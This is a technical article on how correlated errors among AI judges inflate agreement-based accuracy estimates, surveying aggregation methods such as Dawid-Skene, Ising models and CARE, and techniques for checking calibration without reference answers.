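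Error correlation, written φ, measures how closely two judges' errors match. To calculate it, an analyst lists each judge's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlates the two lists. The result is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

Suppose three yes/no judges are each right on 70 percent of items. If their errors are independent, any two are both wrong on 9 percent of items and agree on 58 percent. With an error correlation of 0.39, about the average that Kohli measured among nine AI judges, any two are both wrong on 17 percent and agree on 74 percent. The three-judge formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 85 percent for each judge.

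If the judges all have the same edge over chance, *a*, and every pair has the same error correlation, the mean product of two verdicts is

*a*² + φ(1 − *a*²).

The first term is what independent judges would produce, and the second comes from shared errors. The three-judge formula estimates the edge as the square root of the sum of both terms.

| True accuracy | Estimate if φ = 0 | Estimate if φ = 0.1 | Estimate if φ = 0.39 |
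|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 81% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 94% |

Shared errors inflate the estimated accuracy of the worst judges the most. At an error correlation of 0.39, judges who are no better than a coin flip appear to be right 81 percent of the time. A larger panel wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If nine judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, every pair also has the same covariance, which is the pattern that independent errors would produce too.

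Shared errors can also make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose only judges 1 and 2 share errors, again with a correlation of 0.39, while judge 3 errs independently. All three are still right 70 percent of the time, but the formula puts judges 1 and 2 at 85 percent and judge 3 at 61 percent. A weighted vote based on these figures would give the least weight to judge 3, the only one whose errors are independent of the others'.

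### Difficulty alone is enough

Differences in item difficulty inflate the accuracy estimate for unnamed pairs, and they also create correlated errors between judges who share no bias. Suppose every judge is right on the easy half of the items and flips a coin on the hard half. Each judge's accuracy is then 75 percent. Two judges agree on all the easy items and half the hard ones, which is 75 percent of the total, and the agreement formula converts this to an accuracy of 85 percent. The coin flips are independent, but the error correlation over the whole set is 0.33 because all the errors fall on the hard half.

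The formula overestimates the judges' average edge because agreement on an item depends on the square of their edge on that item. Here the edge is 1 on the easy half and 0 on the hard half, so the true average is 0.5. The average of the squares is also 0.5, but the formula takes its square root, which gives 0.71. The overestimate grows as the items vary more in difficulty.

Estimates based on agreement overstate accuracy when the judges find the same items hard, but can understate it when they find different items hard. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each knows the answers to exactly the half on which the other guesses. They agree on only 50 percent of the questions, so both appear to be guessing on all of them, even though each is right 75 percent of the time.

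An analyst who knew which items were hard could apply the formula to each half separately, get 100 and 50 percent, and average them to get the correct 75 percent, but usually nobody knows this in advance. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) lists the assumptions of equal difficulty and independent errors among the main limitations of Dawid and Skene's model.

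### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's nine judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli used the 100 human labels for each sentence pair to calculate the error correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391.

To convert this average into an effective number of votes, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

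*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ̄),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average error correlation. Averaging over *k* independent judges divides the variance of their errors by *k*. Correlated errors cancel less, and *n*_eff is the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by the same amount. For this panel it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, but a calculation without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

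More judges of the same kind would add very little. As *k* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/φ̄, which is 2.6 here. Five of the nine judges already provided an average of 1.96 effective votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. To estimate how independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated each judge's votes separately, using that judge's actual error rates for each label and level of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94 percent of the time. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1 percent actually were.

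Difficulty explains little of this gap, at least as Kohli measured it. Sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed accounted for 6.8 percent of the 22-point gap, and sorting them into ten groups accounted for 13.5 percent. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what AI models find hard, so shared errors on a pair that is easy for people but confuses every model would count as unexplained by difficulty.

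Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. This doesn't explain everything, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed.

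Kohli ran the original study on MNLI, then repeated it on two other sentence datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
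| Accuracy of Dawid–Skene labels | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Compared with a plain majority vote, the Dawid–Skene algorithm scored 1.3 points lower on MNLI and 0.8 points higher on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points. A method that also used the measured correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote on every benchmark except MNLI, where it was 0.2 points behind, but nobody could have identified that judge without reference answers.

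Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

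Human raters seem to do better, with 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, but Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from that item's pool. This removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, so the figure reflects only the differences between items.

All these correlations depend on reference answers, because an analyst has to know which verdicts are wrong before correlating the errors. Correlating the verdicts themselves isn't a substitute, because scores also correlate when judges correctly recognize good answers. *RoPoLL* (2026) correlates the scores of 13 AI judges, reports averages of 0.49 to 0.71, and derives a ceiling of about 1.4 to 2.0 effective votes. By the same calculation, 13 perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 and a single effective vote.

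### How widely models share errors

Kohli's panel is small, but larger comparisons also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This agreement rate differs from φ, which measures whether two models are wrong on the same items. On yes/no questions, the agreement rate would always be 100 percent because there is only one wrong option.

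| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and those would attract independent test-takers too. But tempting options can't easily explain why some pairs of models share wrong answers so much more often than others. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

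Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Improving each judge may therefore make a panel's votes less independent than its members' accuracy would suggest.

The same study shows that using a judge model's answers as the answer key for other models overstates the accuracy of weaker models and understates the accuracy of stronger ones. A weaker model's wrong answer counts as correct if the judge made the same mistake, and a stronger model gets no credit for correctly answering a question that the judge got wrong.

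Sometimes nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 confident errors by another type of automated judge and gave the same items to three large language models. The models repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, as with Kohli's hardest items. Several people had labeled 72 of the 84 items, and they all agreed on only five of those.

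Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) replicated Kohli's figure with a different design in *SynthAVE*, a study of product listings. Seven models, each with three prompts, checked whether a product's text supported a stated attribute such as its color. These 21 configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, giving about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

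Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly beat its best member, by 95.2 to 92.1 percent, but the reference answers favored the panel. A program had generated a label for each of the 12,726 products, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without review whenever the panel's majority matched it. If the program and the majority made the same mistake, the majority's answer counted as correct and any judge that gave the right answer counted as wrong.

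An expert who audited 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, none of them among the 100 with unanimous votes. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this audit that 2.1 percent of the final labels are still wrong. That isn't much less than the panel's three-point lead, so part of the lead could come from scoring against wrong labels.

### Grouping judges that share errors

An analyst can try to detect shared errors from the votes and adjust for them. Jaffe and colleagues (2015) assume that the judges fall into groups. Each group has a hidden yes/no verdict that its members copy imperfectly, and these verdicts are independent of one another given the true answer.

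The method finds the groups by comparing covariances. For four judges with independent errors,

cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ = cov₁₄ × cov₂₃,

because each side contains all four judges' edges once. If the judges are 70 percent accurate and half the true answers are "yes", each covariance is 0.16 and both sides equal 0.026. If judges 1 and 2 have an error correlation of 0.39, cov₁₂ rises to 0.49 and the left side to 0.078. The method adds up such discrepancies over all choices of judges 3 and 4. Pairs with large totals probably belong to the same group.

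The rest of the calculation applies a method for independent judges twice. The first pass, run within each group, estimates the group's hidden verdict on every item. The second treats those verdicts as the votes of independent judges.

Jaffe and colleagues tested this on a competition in which about 100 programs looked for cancer mutations in DNA. The table gives balanced error, the average of the error rates on actual positives and actual negatives, for three datasets.

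| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Model with independent errors | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| The same, given every program's true accuracy | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Model with groups | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Giving the independence model the true accuracies did not change these figures, so its remaining errors came from counting related programs as separate evidence, not from wrong estimates of each program's accuracy. The grouped model corrected some of this but still did worse than the best single program on the second dataset. In simulations with 20 judges and one dependent group, the method did nearly as well as possible when the group had up to six members, but it often failed to identify larger groups.

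### Modeling every pair

AI judges may not fall into neat groups. One judge might share training data with a second and a prompt with a third. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, make this objection to grouping and instead link every pair of judges. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For a true answer *y*, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

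exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ *w*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ),

where *v* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The number *h*ⱼ sets judge *j*'s own tendency to vote "yes", and *w*ⱼₖ, the coupling, makes judges *j* and *k* more or less likely to vote "yes" together. If every coupling is zero, the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

If the couplings are the same for true positives and true negatives, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote. If they differ, how much the judges agree is also evidence of the right answer. Suppose each judge says "yes" half the time whatever the truth, but the judges nearly all vote alike on true positives and split evenly on true negatives. An analyst who assumes independence learns nothing from these votes, but one who looks at how evenly they split can identify almost every true positive, including those on which nearly every judge votes "no".

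That case is extreme, but Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for judges who are each better than guessing. As the number of judges grows, the error rate of the best possible rule can fall to zero while the rule that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of items wrong.

The researchers tested the model with ten AI judges on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, a comment is toxic, or a summary is accurate. The methods learned from unlabeled votes, and they used reference answers only to score the results.

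| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, independent errors | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The best Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points, a far larger gain than Kohli got from other methods. The comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which Kohli found hard to beat. It also measures only the accuracy of the combined labels, not whether the model estimates each judge's accuracy correctly.

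This flexibility adds unknowns. With separate couplings, the model has *k*² + *k* + 1 unknowns for *k* judges. Four judges give 21 unknowns but only 15 free vote frequencies to estimate them from, and five give 31 of each. Even with enough frequencies, it may be impossible to tell agreement due to the truth from agreement due to couplings. The model also excludes shared errors that couplings between pairs can't describe. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, since votes alone can't determine prevalence when errors may be related in any way.

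### Separating quality from other influences

Statisticians use the term confounder for an irrelevant feature that influences several judges at once, such as an answer's length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a response to the answer's true quality and to one or more confounders.

The method starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how two judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It then splits this matrix in two. One part has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other has a simple structure and represents hidden factors that influence many judges at once.

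The split doesn't identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest variation shared across judges and that confounders are weaker or affect fewer judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that assumption is doubtful.

The version of CARE for numerical scores had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with such scores. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was on UltraFeedback, where it reduced the error by 26.8 percent, from 0.851 to 0.623. Its error was 3 to 25 percent lower than that of the best alternative on each dataset. On scientific peer reviews, one of the confounders it found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the method can point to features worth investigating.

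Results were less consistent on six datasets with yes/no labels or preferences. One version of CARE reached 77.9 percent on a dataset where a majority vote got 70.1 percent and Dawid–Skene got 55.1 percent. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, the two versions of CARE scored 69.5 and 54.3 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for a majority vote. Someone without reference answers would have had little basis for choosing the better version.

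### Comparing judges within and across families

Often an analyst knows which judges come from the same developer, and can use this to test for shared errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, writes a judge's numerical score as

score = *t* + *c* + *f* + *e*,

where *t* is true quality, *c* is an error common to all judges, *f* is an error common to one family and *e* is the judge's own error. Two judges from the same family share *t*, *c* and *f*, while judges from different families share only *t* and *c*. The average covariance within families minus the average across families therefore equals the variance of *f*.

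In simulations with six judges from three families, this test raised a false alarm in 4 of 100 datasets without family errors. It detected the family errors in all 100 datasets at each strength tested. It needs at least two families, one of them with two or more judges, and nobody has yet validated it on real judges.

Removing the family errors still leaves *t* and *c* mixed together. To separate them, Sunkavalli adds two outside sets of scores, called anchors, whose errors may partly overlap with *c*. Let *K* be the covariance between judges from different families, *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances of the judges with each anchor, and *P* the covariance between the anchors. The variance of true quality is then

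(*K* × *P* − *M*₁ × *M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂).

For example, if *K* = 1.8, *M*₁ = 1.2, *M*₂ = 1.4 and *P* = 1.1, the result is 0.30/0.30, or 1. The remaining 0.8 of *K* is the variance of the common error.

This result requires all judges to be equally sensitive to quality and equally sensitive to the common error. If they are, and there are no family errors, all pairs of judges have the same covariance, which an analyst can check without reference answers. Both real panels that Sunkavalli tested failed this check. In one, three people rated 431 stories, and in the other, six AI judges from six providers scored 499 answers. The check measures how much the covariances differ between pairs. It gave 0.589 for the human raters, above the threshold of 0.247, and 0.175 for the AI judges, above their threshold of 0.064.

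Ignoring a failed check can produce badly wrong estimates, as the AI panel shows. Sunkavalli built three artificial anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' common error. The formula estimated these correlations at 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first anchor was free of the common error but appeared to share almost all of it, and the third estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

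### When every source shares the error

The methods above detect shared errors from uneven similarity among judges, such as two judges who agree more than the others do or a family whose members are unusually alike. They cannot detect an error that affects every judge in the same way, because it does not make some judges more alike than others.

Suppose three judges accept answers that look polished and reject the rest. Polish matches correctness on 70 percent of answers. Each judge correctly identifies whether an answer is polished 90 percent of the time, and the judges make mistakes about polish independently. A judge is right when it identifies polish correctly and polish matches correctness, or when it makes a mistake about polish and polish is misleading. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent. Any two judges agree on 82 percent of answers, and the three-judge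 formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 90 percent.

That 90 percent is the judges' accuracy at detecting polish. Their errors about polish are independent, so the votes fit Dawid and Skene's model perfectly, with polish in place of the true answer. Votes from three hundred more judges of the same kind would fit just as well. Jaffe and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their own model, where a single hidden variable that influences every judge can be the true answer.

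The newer methods have the same weakness. If polish causes more shared variation than correctness does, CARE's default rule selects polish as the quality factor. Sunkavalli proves that when an influence affects all judges and anchors equally, the formula adds the influence's variance to its estimate of the variance in true quality, without warning.

Only information from outside the votes can resolve this. Human ratings help if people don't make the same mistake as the AI judges, but people may also prefer polished answers. In one of Sunkavalli's simulations, a method wrongly treated one anchor as error-free. It then estimated a second anchor's error correlation at almost exactly zero, when the true value was 0.5.

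Checking the claims themselves is safer than relying on agreement between judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for situations in which AI judges tend to miss the same false claims, and checks risky "accept" decisions against evidence. A small sample of reliable reference answers would also reveal which judges reward polish. On 50 checked answers, each of these judges would be right about 33 times, rather than the 45 estimated from their agreement.

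## Testing confidence and informativeness without known answers

A judge's confidence figures alone don't show whether it is calibrated. If it assigns 80 percent confidence to 1,000 verdicts, the figures are the same whether 800 or 500 of the verdicts are right. Developers therefore normally group verdicts by stated confidence and use reference answers to measure each group's gap between average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts have 80 percent confidence and 70 percent of those are right, while the other half have 60 percent confidence and 60 percent of those are right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 5 percentage points.

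Without reference answers, an analyst can test a judge's calibration by using labels from fallible annotators and correcting for their mistakes, or by comparing the judge with another model whose confidence is more trustworthy. Peer prediction measures how well one source's answer predicts the answers of others, and does not test calibration.

### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

Suppose a predictor gives a group of items an 80 percent chance of being "yes", and annotators say "yes" to 66 percent of them. The 14-point gap combines the predictor's errors with the annotators'. If annotators say "yes" to 90 percent of items whose true answer is "yes" and 10 percent of items whose true answer is "no", even a perfectly calibrated predictor would seem overconfident, because annotators would say "yes" to only 74 percent of these items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

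Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, remove the annotators' part of the gap by inverting their error rates:

corrected frequency = (share of "yes" − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the example this is (0.66 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 70 percent, so the predictor is overconfident by 10 points. A developer who lowered its confidence from 80 percent to the annotators' 66 percent would make it underconfident by 4 points.

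Labeling more items doesn't remove this bias. A majority vote can nearly remove it if the annotators are accurate and their errors are independent. Three annotators with the rates above would give a majority "yes" on 68.9 percent of the items, close to the true 70 percent.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. With one label on each of 1,000 items, the corrected estimate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the annotators' rates were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the standard error would be about 7.9 points.

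The annotators' error rates are usually unknown too. With three or more annotators, Hanada and Futami estimate them with the Dawid–Skene model. With two, they use Hui and Walter's design, which requires two groups of items with different shares that are actually positive. They form the groups by splitting the items at a threshold on the predictor's score, which doesn't have to be calibrated.

Both versions still require independent errors and outside knowledge that rules out the mirror-image solution. They also assume that an annotator's error rates are the same at every score, which is doubtful because items that leave a predictor unsure may also be hard for people. If the annotators' rates on the 80 percent items were 0.8 and 0.2, the true frequency would be (0.66 − 0.2)/0.6, or 77 percent, and the corrected figure of 70 percent would be 7 points too low, a sizable error. Shared errors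 also make the correction too small, because they inflate the annotators' estimated accuracy.

Hanada and Futami tested the method on four datasets about income, credit defaults, mortgages and medical care. They trained ordinary classifiers, then simulated two to four annotators who gave the wrong label at fixed rates. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, before and after they adjusted the classifiers' probabilities to match the annotations.

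| | Before adjustment | Adjusted to raw annotations | Adjusted to corrected annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Adjusting to raw annotations made calibration worse on three of the four datasets. Adjusting to corrected annotations worked far better, but the simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumptions. The form of the adjustment also matters. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the probabilities with a single number, raised the ECE on MEPS to 12.1 points even with corrected annotations.

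A small ECE is also hard to measure. In another simulation, with 8,000 items and three annotators, the estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor was off by 1.3 points on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each group's gap, so random gaps add up instead of canceling.

In a test with real annotators, Hanada and Futami used photographs that three people had each classified, and reduced the categories to animals and vehicles. The predictor was CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adjusting CLIP's probabilities to the raw annotations cut the ECE measured against those annotations from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but raised the ECE measured against the dataset's original labels. Adjusting them to corrected annotations instead raised the first ECE to 4.3 points and lowered the second. A developer with only the raw annotations would have chosen the worse version. The corrected ECE was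 lower for the better version, even though nobody had established that these annotators' errors were independent.

### Borrowing calibration from a base model

Companies usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions, a step called post-training. Post-training tends to make the model more accurate but also overconfident, while the base model's probabilities stay closer to its actual accuracy. Researchers have therefore tried using the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

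Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, look for contradictions between two models' probabilities. In their example, a primary model estimates the probability that an investment will double in value. It gives 10 percent for half the cases and 70 percent for the other half, which implies that 40 percent will double overall. A reference model gives 50 percent every time, so at least one model must be miscalibrated. If the reference model is calibrated, the primary model must be the miscalibrated one.

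A bettor could exploit the contradiction by trading tickets that each pay $1 if an investment doubles. The bettor would buy tickets at the primary model's prices, which average 40 cents, and sell them at the reference model's price of 50 cents, earning an average of 10 cents per ticket whether or not the investments double.

The method makes the smallest change to the primary model's probabilities that removes the contradiction. Here it raises them to 20 and 80 percent. If the reference is calibrated, this change lowers the mean squared error of the primary model's probabilities by 0.01, whatever the true rate in each group. But the model can still be miscalibrated. If half of the investments in each group double, both new probabilities are off by 30 percentage points.

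Kong and colleagues prove that an improvement can be guaranteed only when the two models contradict each other in this sense. If both models give 80 percent confidence to every answer and only 60 percent of the answers are right, both are overconfident, but they don't contradict each other, so no improvement can be guaranteed.

The guarantee weakens when the reference is miscalibrated. In the example, raising the probabilities to 20 and 80 percent helps only if more than 45 percent of the investments double. If 42 percent do, the primary model's original probabilities were closer. The general theorem subtracts a penalty for the reference's calibration error from the guaranteed gain, and calculating that penalty requires knowing the outcomes.

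The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters each, from three families. The method learned its adjustment from unlabeled multiple-choice questions, then applied it to new ones without using the base model again. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam. DACA, another method that uses no labels, rescales the finished model's confidence to match the base model's on questions where the two give the same answer.

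| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Finished model | 12.7 | 25.3 | 16.6 |
| Finished model, adjusted by Kong and colleagues' method | 3.5 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| Finished model, adjusted by DACA | 9.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Finished model, temperature scaling with labels | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

For Qwen3 and Ministral 3, the method did better than temperature scaling fitted to labeled answers. It did much worse than both alternatives on Llama 3.1, whose base model gave low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers and so provided less information. Accuracy hardly changed for any model.

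A reference also has to be informative. Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and gave each position the same probability, which produced a reference that is calibrated by design but uninformative. With this reference, Qwen3's ECE fell only from 12.7 to 11.5 points.

A developer could use a small labeled sample to test whether the base model is better calibrated than the finished model. On average, this took fewer than 200 labeled answers in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 750 in the ninth. The test only compares the two models, so both may still be poorly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, Ministral's base model had an ECE of 13.5 points, yet the adjustment cut the finished model's ECE from 16.9 to 5.7 points. A flawed reference can therefore be useful even where the theorem guarantees little.

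Multiple-choice questions suit this method because a model can give only a limited number of reports. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles free-text answers. It feeds the finished model's answer into that model's base model and averages the probability the base model gives each token (a word or part of a word). This average is the confidence in the answer. A second version trains a small add-on to estimate the base model's internal state from the finished model's, so the base model doesn't have to process every answer.

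BaseCal has no guarantee like Kong and colleagues' theorem. It relies on the observation that base models are better calibrated, and it treats the predictability of an answer's wording as the chance that the answer is right. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions, in percentage points. "Stated confidence" is the figure the model gives when asked how sure it is.

| | Own token probabilities | Stated confidence | BaseCal, using the base model | Temperature scaling with labels |
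|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 17.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 35.7 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 36.0 | 29.6 | 9.1 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 20.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Across three models and these five datasets, BaseCal had an average ECE of 16.4 points, compared with 28.7 for stated confidence. Tan and colleagues report that BaseCal reduced ECE by an average of 42.9 percent relative to the best earlier methods without labels, and that a version that needs less computation reduced it by 35.3 percent. The ECE of stated confidence varied widely between models. On Natural Questions, it was lower than BaseCal's for OLMo 2 (20.3 against 23.0 points) but much higher for Qwen2.5 (47.2 against 31.6).

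An ECE of 25 or 30 points is still too large to treat the confidence as a probability. The results on TriviaQA and MMLU are much better, but a user without reference answers couldn't tell which kind of dataset new questions resemble. On the free-text datasets, the ECE figures also depend on an AI judge's decisions about which answers were right, although Tan and colleagues compared those decisions with human ones.

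Corrections fitted to labels can work less well on new datasets. When the researchers fitted temperature scaling on one dataset and used it on another, the ECE was 8.9 points higher on average than when they used the same dataset for both. The version of BaseCal that needs less compute did equally well in both cases. Both versions need access to the base model or its output layer, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

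### Finding the panel verdicts most likely to be wrong

Someone who uses a panel of judges may need to decide which verdicts a human should check. Checking only those on which the judges disagree can miss errors, since Kohli's panel was wrong on 9 percent of its unanimous verdicts. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) developed a risk score called SCUR that also accounts for warning signs in unanimous verdicts.

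SCUR applies when judges choose between two answers and report a probability for their choice. It fits a model in which each probability depends on the panel's shared preference on that item, the judge's own tendencies and the conditions of the test, such as the order of the answers. It then calculates three quantities for each verdict:

- How close the panel's average preference is to 50–50, after the model has adjusted for each judge's tendencies.
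- How badly the other judges' responses predict each judge's stated probability.
- How much the probabilities change when someone swaps the two answers or rewords the instructions.

The method converts each quantity into a percentile by comparing it with other unlabeled items. If the percentiles are *u*, *c* and *s*, the risk score is

1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3).

One verdict that split a panel 3–2 had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk score of 0.79. In another case, the panel was unanimous but disagreed with the human label. The first two percentiles were ordinary, at 0.652 and 0.482, but the judges' probabilities were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, which raised the risk score to 0.97.

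Ba and colleagues ranked verdicts by this score on five benchmarks and used the reference labels only to count errors. The table compares the error rate of all verdicts with that of the half ranked safest by SCUR. The last column shows the result of ranking by a simpler measure, the uncertainty of the judges' average probability.

| | All verdicts | Safest half, SCUR | Safest half, simpler measure |
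|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from ranking verdicts by uncertainty at all, and SCUR adds a little more. Its advantage is clearest among unanimous verdicts, where it gave a randomly chosen wrong verdict a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 69 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the simpler measure and 50 percent for chance. But on LLMBar, SCUR was close to chance (54 percent) among verdicts where the panel's average confidence was at least 80 percent.

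The risk score only ranks verdicts relative to one another, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20 percent chance of error. Some verdicts will always rank as the safest, even if the panel is wrong most of the time. On Chatbot Arena, nearly a fifth of the "safest" verdicts disagreed with the human label. If all the judges confidently favor polished answers, even when the answers swap places, none of the three quantities will reveal this preference.

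### Scoring a source by its peers

Websites that collect reviews usually can't check whether a reviewer liked a product, but they can compare reviewers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed turning each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report and paying the rater based on the forecast's accuracy. They proved that honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest.

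Suppose half of all products are good, and raters form a favorable impression of 80 percent of good products and 20 percent of bad ones. After one rater has a favorable impression, the product is good with probability 0.8, and the chance that a second rater also has a favorable impression is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Without the first rater's report, it would be 50 percent. A logarithmic score measures the improvement:

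score = ln(probability of the peer's report given the rater's report / probability without it).

If the rater and the peer both report "favorable", the rater's score is ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31. If the rater reports "favorable" and the peer reports "unfavorable", it is ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. An honest rater has an expected score of 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. A rater who had an unfavorable impression but reports "favorable" has a 32 percent chance of matching the peer, so the expected score is about −0.21.

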